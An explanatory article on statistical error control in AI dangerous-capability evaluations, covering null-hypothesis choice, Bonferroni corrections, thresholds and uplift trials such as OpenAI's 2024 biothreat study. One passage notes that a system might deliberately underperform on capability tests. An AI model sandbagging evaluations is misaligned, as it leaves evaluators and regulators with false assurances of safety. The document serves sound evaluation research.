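# Multiple-testing error control when certifying that an AI system has no hazardous capability

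## What an all-clear claim says and what can go wrong with it

Multiple-testing error control is the part of statistics that deals with conclusions drawn from many tests at once. Any single test can mislead by chance, and the more tests there are, the more likely it is that at least one does. Medical researchers face this problem when a drug trial measures ten outcomes, and so do developers and regulators of artificial intelligence when they check a new system for hazards. They test it for a list of hazardous capabilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, and if they find nothing on any test, they conclude that the system has none of them. That conclusion is an all-clear claim, and the set of hazard tests behind it is a battery.

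### Safety cases and the inability argument

An all-clear claim is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases now appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers and in the International AI Safety Report.

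The simplest argument in a safety case is the inability argument, that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even with every safeguard removed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternatives: control (safeguards would stop the harm), trustworthiness (the system could do harm but won't) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for the system). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability first, then become unable to use it as systems improve, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still treats inability as one of three accepted types of argument, along with control and alignment.

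Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into steps. A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways someone could use the system to cause a catastrophe. Because it would be unsafe to ask a system to build a real weapon, the red team designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not do the real task either. Testers then train the system further on demonstrations of the proxy tasks, to bring out any ability that ordinary questioning would leave hidden. If the system still fails, they have evidence of inability. The argument also needs premises that test scores cannot establish, for example that the extra training does bring out hidden ability and that the red team is about as inventive as the attackers it stands in for.

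Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work this through for cyberattacks. In one of their risk models, a technically minded non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, a standard kind of hacking puzzle. The argument then ultimately rests on a modest claim about a score, for example that the system did no better than a "cybersecurity apprentice" on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks.

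An all-clear claim needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable performance, which developers set in published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviews twelve of these policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. The most common domains are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how testers compare a system with the thresholds. They may check that it scores below an older model already judged safe, test for one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck (such as laboratory technique for making a bioweapon), or have novices rehearse a whole threat scenario with and without the system's help. All three methods help determine whether the system has *any* of the listed capabilities. Developers use capability thresholds more than any other kind,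 although these are only an indirect proxy for risk, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges.

### Why "none of these" is hard to support

"The system has none of these capabilities" is a universal negative. If the list has ten capabilities, the claim combines ten denials, and it is false if even one of the capabilities is present. A good result on the cyber test is little evidence about chemistry, so the claim needs separate support for each capability on the list.

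Concluding that a system is safe also requires the right list of capabilities. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, moving from "safe in each domain" to "safe" requires a separate claim that the developer has identified all the major risk domains and that risks acceptable individually are still acceptable when added together. No test battery checks either part of that claim. An all-clear claim, as used here, is therefore narrower than "the system is safe" because it covers only the capabilities on a stated list.

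The claim about each domain is also a universal negative, and this second one is a bigger problem in practice. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can show that a system has a capability just by demonstrating it. Showing that it lacks one requires the developer to account for every prompt nobody tried, and for the possibility that a sufficiently advanced system underperforms on purpose.

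Thresholds make this inner negative less strict. If the claim for a domain is "the system succeeds on fewer than 1% of attempts", one success in a long run of attempts does not refute it and may even support it. For a system tested on 520 prompts, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a harmful-output rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%. On Kaur's figures, a run with no harmful output favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A run with exactly one still favours it by about 7 to 1, because a system at 1% should have produced around five. A harmful output that testers can reproduce does show that the system is capable of producing it. But an all-clear claim built on thresholds is false only if the true success rate in some domain is at or above the threshold. Testers cannot observe that rate directly, only a count of successes from a limited number of attempts,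 so they need the vocabulary of statistical testing.

### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers keep unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is usually that the drug does nothing. Researchers *reject* it if the results would be sufficiently unlikely for a useless drug, and the threshold they choose for this is called the significance level. At the usual level of 5%, one in twenty trials of a useless drug will show an effect that isn't there.

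That mistake, rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, is a Type I error. A Type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false, which here means missing a drug that works. The power of a test is the probability that it avoids a Type II error. A trial with 80% power against an effect of a given size will miss a real effect of that size one time in five. Power falls when success requires several results together. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, notes that two independent tests with 80% power each have only a 64% chance of both succeeding. It also warns that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not prove it true. The trial may have been too small to detect a real effect.

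The error rates so far belong to one test taken alone; they are per-test error rates. For a set of tests there is also the familywise error rate, the probability of wrongly rejecting *at least one* true null hypothesis in the set. Take ten independent tests at the 5% level, and suppose that all ten null hypotheses are true. Each test avoids a false rejection with probability 0.95. All ten avoid it with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.60. So the chance of at least one false rejection is

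1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40%, the figure that *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* also gives for this case. The rate climbs quickly with the number of tests. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* puts it at 14% for three tests, 26% for six and 54% for fifteen. (The FDA's guidance gives 22% for ten tests, which looks like a contradiction but isn't: it counts only errors in the drug's favour, and allows each test 2.5% of those.) If only four of the ten null hypotheses are true there are only four chances of a false rejection, and the rate falls to about 19%.

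The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With an overall level of 5% and ten tests, each test uses a level of 0.5%. This works however the tests relate to one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, and ten times 0.5% is 5%. If the ten tests are independent, the familywise rate is slightly lower, at 4.9%. The correction is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015) notes that it was first attributed to Olive Jean Dunn. The correction reduces power, because a stricter level for each test makes a real effect easier to miss.

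*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports a simulation that compares every pair of four equally good language models on the same evaluation, six comparisons in all. In 19% of 2,000 repetitions, uncorrected tests at the 5% level found at least one difference that did not exist. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. The uncorrected rate is below the roughly 26% that independent tests would give, because comparisons that share a model tend to produce errors together. Errors in hazard tests run on a single system may well be correlated in a similar way, so the 40% above is better read as a benchmark than as a forecast for any particular battery of tests.

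### False certification and false alarm

An evaluator deciding whether to make an all-clear claim can make two kinds of error. A false certification is making the claim when the system has at least one of the listed capabilities, and a false alarm is withholding it when the system has none of them.

False certifications and false alarms have quite different consequences. After a false certification, the developer may release a hazardous system without the safeguards it needs, and sometimes nobody can undo the release. Goemans and colleagues give the example of an openly published model, which its developer cannot effectively take offline because other people have copies. A false alarm leads to delay, further testing and perhaps unnecessary safeguards, but it need not end the project. The frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes typically use two thresholds in sequence, and a system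 that crosses the first goes on to a second assessment of whether training or deployment is still acceptable.

A false certification is an error of the whole battery. The corresponding error in a single test is a missed hazard, where the test reports a capability absent when it is present. A missed hazard doesn't always lead to a false certification. If a system has exactly one of the ten capabilities, missing it is enough for a false certification, provided the other nine tests report no hazard. If the system has three, a false certification requires the battery to miss all three.

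Which of these mistakes is the Type I error depends on the evaluator's null hypothesis. A reader who learned from drug trials that "Type I" means "false positive" may wrongly assume that it means a false alarm in every setting.

| Starting assumption for a domain | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is absent (hazard-absent null) | False alarm | Missed hazard |
| The capability is at or above the threshold (hazard-present null) | Missed hazard | False alarm |

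The meaning of the 40% figure depends on the null. Under hazard-absent nulls, it is the chance that a harmless system is flagged on at least one of ten tests. Under hazard-present nulls, it is the chance that a system with all ten capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, gets a clean result in at least one domain. That is bad, but much less serious than a false certification, which would require all ten results to be clean. If a safety case reports "a 5% error rate" without naming its null, readers can't tell which mistake that rate limits.

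### The running example

The running example is an evaluator with a list of ten hazard domains and one test for each. Each test consists of repeated, independent attempts at a proxy task, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. A capability counts as present if the system's true success rate is at least 1%, called the threshold rate. The error level is 5%.

An attacker who can try 500 times with a system that succeeds one per cent of the time should expect about five successes, so it can be reasonable to count a capability as "present" at that rate. Someone has to choose the threshold rate, because no statistical argument can determine it. Similarly, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification scheme for AI regulation in which a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability before any technical work starts, on the ground that engineering considerations alone cannot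 determine it.

A capability that rarely succeeds is also easy to miss. A system that succeeds 1% of the time will fail 100 attempts in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a clean result from 100 attempts is fairly common even when the system has the capability.

The evaluator first states the claim and chooses the null hypothesis. That choice determines how to treat the ten tests as a set, and the treatment differs between tests for hazard and tests for safety. The evaluator then sets the error levels according to how much harm a missed hazard could do and works out how many attempts each test needs. The last two steps are to check whether the stated error rates hold in practice and to word the conclusion that a clean battery supports.

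## Stating the claim so that safety has to be shown

An evaluator with a list of ten domains still has to decide, before the first attempt, what to assume about each one. The same data can lead to opposite verdicts depending on that assumption.

Suppose the system fails all 100 attempts at the cyber task. Under the hazard-absent null, the results are consistent with the assumption that the system can't do the task, so the evaluator keeps that assumption and reports "no evidence of capability". The results are also consistent with the hazard-present null, because a system with a success rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts. Under that null, the evaluator can't clear the domain.

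If the test is cut to 20 attempts, a system at the 1% threshold fails all of them 82% of the time. Under the hazard-absent null, a shorter test is therefore more likely to look reassuring. Under the hazard-present null, 20 attempts cannot clear any system, because a hazardous system at the threshold would usually fail them all too. Noise has the same effect in studies that compare people who have the system's help with people who don't. It hides real differences, so a noisier study is more likely to find "no significant difference".

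The choice of null hypothesis also changes a developer's incentive to test. If the null is that the hazard is absent, a developer who wants to release a system does best with a small, cheap test, but if the null is that the hazard is present, they have a reason to test more.

Medical researchers have drawn conclusions from underpowered trials for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a statistics note for doctors, objects to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (1978) re-examined 71 such trials to see whether each had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement. Fifty had too few to detect a 50% improvement, and 67 had too few to detect a 25% improvement. Treating such a result as proof of no effect can lead doctors to abandon a useful treatment, and in safety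 testing it can leave a hazard undetected. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, report that several widely cited AI evaluations that found no dangerous capability similarly had too little power at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

Toxicologists call a test a proof of hazard if the starting assumption is that a substance is harmless, and a proof of safety if the starting assumption is that it does harm. In both cases, the data must overturn the assumption. In 1985, the biostatistician Irwin Bross published a paper in *Biometrics* titled *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard*.

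In the running example, showing safety takes far more attempts than showing a hazard. One success in the first five attempts is enough to reject, at the 5% level, the assumption that the success rate is 1% or less, because a system with a 1% rate would succeed that early only 4.9% of the time. Rejecting the opposite assumption, that the rate is at least 1%, takes about 300 attempts without a single success. A hazard may be large enough to find quickly, since a system that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. Showing safety requires ruling out every rate down to the 1% threshold, so even a system that can never do the task has to be tested about 300 times.

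Regulators have often tested for hazard instead of requiring the harder proof of safety. *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (1985) discusses a drug that an FDA advisory committee had assessed, and questions what the double negative "no proof of unsafety" means. In a conference abstract, the biostatistician Ludwig Hothorn (2021) makes the same complaint about toxicology, writing that regulators routinely use proof of hazard although proof of safety would be more appropriate.

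Pesticide regulation offers an example of the switch. *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* asks for field studies that start from the assumption that the product harms bees, on the grounds that a product reaches this stage only if cheaper, earlier tests could not exclude a risk. An AI system that has crossed a developer's first warning threshold is in much the same position, so it seems odd to begin the next round of tests by assuming that it is harmless.

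### The test and its confidence bound

Drug developers use the same structure. A company that sells a generic copy of a drug has to show that the copy behaves like the original. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a tiny study could easily miss a real one. The company instead uses an equivalence test, in which it states in advance how large a difference would matter, assumes that the real difference is at least that large, and then tries to refute the assumption. When the only concern is whether the new product is worse, the study is called a non-inferiority trial. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes this as a test of whether a new product is "not unacceptably worse" than an existing one.

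Drug side effects fit this one-sided form well. Beasley describes a rule under which a company may claim that a drug does not raise the incidence of a side effect only if the upper confidence bound on the ratio of incidences, drug to control, is below 1.3. The rule is strict because the company will often need an observed ratio below 1 to meet it, meaning the side effect was less common with the drug than without it.

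For a single hazard domain, the hypotheses take the form that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use. Write p for the system's true success rate and p₀ for the threshold rate, here 1%. Then

null hypothesis: p ≥ p₀  
alternative: p < p₀

The evaluator counts the successes and calculates the probability of a count that low or lower if p were exactly p₀. If that probability is 5% or less, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and clears the domain. Calculating only at the threshold is enough because a system with a higher rate is even less likely to produce so few successes. The chance of missing a hazard is therefore at most 5% for every hazardous rate, and is highest at the threshold.

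The evaluator can reach the same verdict with a confidence bound. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest success rate that the data do not rule out at the 5% level, and the evaluator clears the domain if this bound is below the threshold rate. If the system fails all 100 of its attempts, the bound is just under 3%, so the evaluator cannot clear the domain at a threshold of 1%. Reporting the bound also lets readers apply a different threshold. A regulator who thinks 5% is right for this task can see that the same data would have cleared the domain.

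Studies of people replace the success rate with uplift, which is how much better people do with the system than without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) divide performance with the system by performance without it, and suggest 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that should cause concern. They also say that researchers who find no significant uplift should run an equivalence test, with bounds set in advance, before claiming safety. They recommend a two-sided test, but only the upper bound matters for a hazard claim, because making would-be attackers perform worse is not a reason to withhold a system.

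The hazard-present null penalises small samples and random noise, but it does not protect against a test that is insensitive in a way no sample size reveals. Senn (1993) describes this problem for trials that compare a new drug with an established one. Such a trial can prove that it was able to detect a difference only by finding one, so a trial that shows equivalence does not show that it could have detected a difference. Similarly, an AI system that fails 300 attempts because the testers connected its tools wrongly will pass the one-sided test.

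### A trial of novices in a wet laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology with possible harmful uses. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The investigators randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, or primary endpoint, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

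Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect uplift, so their null hypothesis was that the models don't help. They did not come close to rejecting it (p = 0.76). To use the trial as evidence of safety, a reader has to check how large an uplift the data rule out. The upper ends of the two intervals rule out a success rate more than 2.62 times as high with the models, or more than 6.9 percentage points higher. Whether these limits are low enough to be reassuring depends on the margin.

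| Uplift that would count as hazardous | Upper limit from the trial | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the success rate (the example from Vaccaro and colleagues) | 2.62 times | Yes |
| 21.6 points more (the investigators' planning assumption) | 6.9 points | Yes |
| 15 points more (a survey of experts and forecasters before the results) | 6.9 points | Yes |
| 2 times the success rate | 2.62 times | No |
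| 1.3 times the success rate (the side-effect rule from Beasley) | 2.62 times | No |

The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly stricter than a one-sided test at the 5% level. By a rough calculation, the one-sided 5% bound is about 2.2, which still doesn't exclude a doubling. The investigators set none of these values as a safety margin in advance, so the table doesn't certify anything and only illustrates how much the conclusion depends on which margin is chosen.

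The trial rules out the large effects that many people expected. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors reports that the result surprised most domain experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Lowering them seems reasonable given the first three rows of the table.

The trial had little power to detect smaller effects because so few people in either group finished. The investigators had planned for a success rate of 18.8% with the internet alone, but the actual rate was 6.6%. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even if language models had doubled the odds, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

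The low success rate also makes the absolute figures look better than they should. *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* describes this problem in drug trials, where a margin fixed in percentage points can allow a very large relative increase if the control group has fewer events than expected. In the wet-laboratory trial, a margin of 15 points would have allowed the success rate to more than triple, from 6.6% to 21.6%.

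Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks after seeing the results. It put the uplift for a "typical" task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) The primary endpoint's interval has the same upper end by coincidence. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The model gives a probability of about 86% that language models help at least a little on a typical task, so the trial should not be read as evidence of no effect. The abstract concludes that language models "did not substantially increase" completion, but it doesn't define "substantially" with a number, which an evaluator would need.

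The trial also tested a narrower claim than "language models give no dangerous help with biology". Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. METR's commentary adds that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, since 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image for help. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because help to experts matters more and will become dangerous sooner. This objection doesn't affect the trial's statistics, but it means that a developer who wants to show that a model gives no dangerous help with biology needs a separate claim about experts, with its own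 margin and data.

### Where the threshold rate comes from

The one-sided test needs a threshold rate, and a success rate per attempt is hard to judge on its own. What matters to an attacker is the chance of succeeding at least once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, that chance over n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt it is 63% over 100 attempts. To set a threshold, the evaluator can run the formula backwards. If q is the highest acceptable chance that a user ever succeeds, the threshold rate should be

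p₀ = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n).

The last column of the table takes q to be 5%.

| Attempts a user can make | Chance of at least one success at 1% per attempt | Threshold rate that keeps this chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0051% |

By this standard, the 1% threshold in the running example suits a user who gets about five attempts, but it is roughly twenty times too high for a user who gets 100. So two domains with the same stakes can need very different thresholds, depending on how easily a user can try again.

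In some kinds of cyberattack, trying again takes almost no effort, and the attacker can see straight away whether an attempt has worked. Laboratory work is slower. Hong and colleagues let participants repeat each task as often as they liked over eight weeks, yet for the four tasks after basic pipetting, the median number of attempts needed to succeed was between two and four. Someone who asks for 100 protocols and can't tell the good one from the 99 bad ones has to test them in the laboratory, so the relevant number of attempts is the number the laboratory can run.

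The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely exactly true. If a system fails because it lacks some knowledge, it will probably fail the same way next time, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then below 63%. But users learn from their failures and change their approach, which raises the chance. The 63% is therefore best treated as a starting point for choosing a threshold.

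An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success, because scoring only the whole project can make a hazardous system look harmless. Suppose a harmful project has three steps and the system gets each step right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole project in 0.1% of runs, so testers have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one success in 50 runs. But a user who can check each step before moving on, and who gets 50 tries at each, has about a 98% chance of completing all three.

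The biology studies show how much the definition can change a result. On the primary endpoint of the wet-laboratory trial, the group with language models did slightly worse. On cell culture alone it did better, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a difference that just missed significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the cell-culture difference was significant. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models was ahead on 21. The investigators also lowered the yield that counted as successful virus production to a fifth of the original requirement, because they had supplied only small amounts of material. They made this change after the study ended but before they knew who had been in which group, so that knowledge could not have influenced their decision.

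*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and coding tasks, and found that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper puts the improvement at 4.16 times, with a confidence interval on the odds ratio from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval lies above 2, so with a margin of twice the odds, the evaluator would have to report a hazard. The laboratory trial, with a margin of twice the success rate, would be inconclusive. The two results are compatible because answering questions about a procedure is only part of carrying it out. But anyone who claims "no uplift in biology" in a safety case has to specify whether they mean computer-based tasks or laboratory work.

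### The objection that nobody can prove a zero

A sceptic would be right that no amount of testing can show that a system completely lacks a capability. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that data can never establish that a quantity has one exact value, such as zero, because that would require an estimate with no bias and infinite precision. Even after 10,000 failures in 10,000 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.03%.

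The paper solves this by replacing the single value with a range. No test can show that the success rate is zero, but 300 failures in a row can support the claim that it is below 1%. Toxicologists made a similar change when they stopped asking for absolute safety. Using a method that the statistician Nathan Mantel developed, they look for a "virtually safe" dose, and the more animals they test without seeing a toxic response, the higher the dose they may declare virtually safe. The conclusion is weaker than a claim of zero risk. A developer who has passed the test may say that the system succeeds less than 1% of the time on this task, but not that it is unable to do the task.

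A more practical objection is that nobody knows where the margin should be. Hothorn (2023), in *Statistical design and analysis of field trials on non-target species*, concedes that researchers testing agricultural chemicals want a proof of safety but fall back on proof of hazard because they don't know how much harm each species can tolerate. Elsewhere Hothorn insists that a proof of safety requires a threshold for how large an effect is tolerable. Developers of AI systems often have the same problem, because many of the capabilities that worry them have no agreed success rate at which they become dangerous.

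Requiring proof of hazard instead does not remove the margin. An evaluator who runs 100 attempts, sees no success and declares the capability absent has in effect accepted any success rate up to about 3%. With 20 attempts the figure is about 14%. In both cases the number of attempts sets the margin, and readers of the safety case may never learn what it was. A stated margin of 1% may be wrong, but a reviewer can at least dispute it. The evaluator also has to state the margin before the results come in. Someone who chooses it afterwards can always report that the system passed, for example by seeing an upper bound of 2.62 and then deciding that only a tripling would be dangerous.

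## Correcting for many tests when the tests look for hazard

Many evaluators still start each test from the null hypothesis that the hazard is absent, and make the all-clear claim if no test rejects it. This design comes naturally to anyone trained on experiments, because its null is the usual "no effect". It suits uplift studies, so suppose the evaluator in the running example now has one uplift study for each of the ten domains.

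The ten nulls together form an intersection null, the hypothesis that there is no uplift in any domain. One significant result is enough to reject it. The evaluator might apply the Bonferroni correction, testing each domain at 0.5%, to reduce the 40% chance of flagging a harmless system.

When each test's null hypothesis is that the hazard is absent, correcting for multiple tests limits false alarms but makes missed hazards more likely.

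### The cost in missed hazards

Suppose each study has 80% power to detect the uplift that worries the evaluator, and that the estimates follow a normal distribution. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null when the estimated uplift is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. (The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between repeats of the study.) For 80% power, the true uplift has to lie another 0.842 standard errors higher, at about 2.486. At the 0.5% level the bar moves up to 2.576, so

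power = Φ(2.486 − 2.576) ≈ 0.46,

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The chance of a missed hazard rises from 20% to about 54%, with the same participants and the same data. Even an estimate exactly equal to the uplift the evaluator fears would now count as "not significant".

If the system gives uplift in exactly one domain, it is falsely certified when the test for that domain misses the uplift and the other nine tests raise no alarm. The probability of this is about 51% with the correction and about 13% without it. The second figure is lower partly because a false alarm in another domain sometimes holds up the release by luck. An evaluator who investigates the false alarm and dismisses it will then clear the system anyway, so 20% is a more realistic estimate without the correction.

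Each test loses more power as the list of domains grows. With 20 domains the power of each test falls to 37%, and with 100 it falls to 21%. A developer can therefore make an alarm in any one domain less likely by adding tests in others. This can also happen unintentionally, for example if someone splits "cyber" into five sub-skills to be thorough and the evaluator divides the 5% among all the tests.

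The evaluator can restore the lost power with a larger sample. To have 80% power at the 0.5% level, each study needs about 1.9 times as many participants. Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning uplift studies for at least 95% power at the 5% level, which takes about 1.75 times as many participants as 80% power. A study planned that way would still have about 76% power after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. They also want corrections to be lenient, because strict ones "can hide real risks", and ask researchers to report p-values both with and without the correction. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null is true.)

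### OpenAI's study of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early uplift study, shows what the correction can do in practice. It tested whether GPT-4, then the company's leading model, helped people find information for making a biological weapon. The participants were 50 experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

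Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tasks were written and involved no laboratory work. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had GPT-4. The researchers also recorded how long the tasks took and asked participants to rate their difficulty.

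| Average gain with GPT-4, in points on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The researchers found no clear gain in innovation, time or difficulty. For every metric, task and cohort, they compared the groups with one-sided t-tests, which test for a difference between two averages. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. A second test that uses ranks instead of averages gave the same result. The researchers also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, their threshold for increased concern. More people with GPT-4 reached that score on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant.

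Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI divided the 5% level by 50, it ran each test at the 0.1% level. With 25 people in each arm, a test for an uplift of about 0.7 standard deviations has 80% power at the 5% level but only about 27% at the 0.1% level. The uplift would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to give 80% power at the 0.1% level, which is very large for a study of people.

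According to a footnote to the accuracy results, the difference would have been significant if the researchers had assessed only total accuracy, with no adjustment for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's summary nevertheless describes the finding as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of language models, argued soon afterwards that OpenAI had used the wrong analysis. In his view, the Bonferroni correction guards against researchers trying many unrelated comparisons and reporting the one that worked. He argued that OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test on the combined accuracy scores. He called the correction the opposite of p-hacking because it turned a significant result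 into a non-significant one, and thought OpenAI had probably made the mistake through inexperience.

The main objection is correct. OpenAI built the study as a "tripwire" to warn if a model increased access to dangerous information. For that purpose, the researchers needed to know whether GPT-4 helped at all, and running 50 separate tests at a very strict significance level is a poor way to find out. The correction would make more sense if they had wanted to identify which stages or metrics GPT-4 helped with.

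But the footnote doesn't settle the matter in Marcus's favour either. It gives no p-value, and it doesn't specify whether the significant difference was among the experts, the students or both. Accuracy was also one of five metrics. It was the natural choice, but the case would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance. Marcus asks for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which seems the right remedy. Hong and colleagues later came close to this in their trial of novices in a wet laboratory. They preregistered the trial and filed a statistical analysis plan before learning who had been in which group.

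Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. In each of the five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point threshold with GPT-4 than without it, which he compares to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. A few especially good researchers assigned to the GPT-4 group by chance could raise its count in every task. Marcus also cites the formulation task, where four of 25 experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favor would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and he picked this task after seeing the results.

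He is right about the sample size, and right that a non-significant result cannot prove there is no effect. OpenAI seems never to have replied to him publicly, but it had already conceded much of this in the study. The researchers wrote that with 100 participants they could detect only very large effects, and that common statistical methods aim to limit false positives, while false negatives may be much more harmful when assessing a model's risk.

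In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) described the correction as the critics' core objection and reported that the results would have been significant without it. The footnote supports that claim only for total accuracy, not for the separate results for each task and metric. Walsh's criticism of the scoring is more useful. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This would hide any help GPT-4 gave with later steps, and no choice of significance level could reveal it.

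Neither side looked closely at the words "at most", which set an upper limit on the uplift. A significance test against zero doesn't supply such a limit, but the footnote allows a rough estimate of one. If it refers to the experts, and the researchers used a one-sided test at the 5% level, then the 0.88-point gain was at least as large as the test's margin of error. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the gain plus that margin, so it is at most about 1.8 points. Whether the data support "at most a mild uplift" depends on whether 1.8 points on a 10-point scale counts as mild. OpenAI did not claim to know, and called for more research on what size of effect would matter.

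### When a correction is due

Statisticians and scientists have argued for decades about when to correct for multiple tests. The psychologist Mark Rubin (2021) argues in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing* that the answer depends on how many significant results a researcher needs to draw the conclusion.

| Kind of testing | Question in a hazard battery | Significant results needed | Is a correction due? |
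|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | Is there uplift in at least one domain? | One or more | Yes |
| Conjunction | Is there uplift in every domain? | All of them | No |
| Individual | Is there uplift in chemistry? | The one for chemistry | No |

In disjunction testing, every extra test is another chance to wrongly reject the intersection null. Extra tests don't add this risk in conjunction testing, which has the form of an intersection-union test, because a single non-significant result blocks the conclusion. In individual testing, the cyber result doesn't affect the conclusion about chemistry, so the error rate for chemistry stays at 5% however many other domains the evaluator tests.

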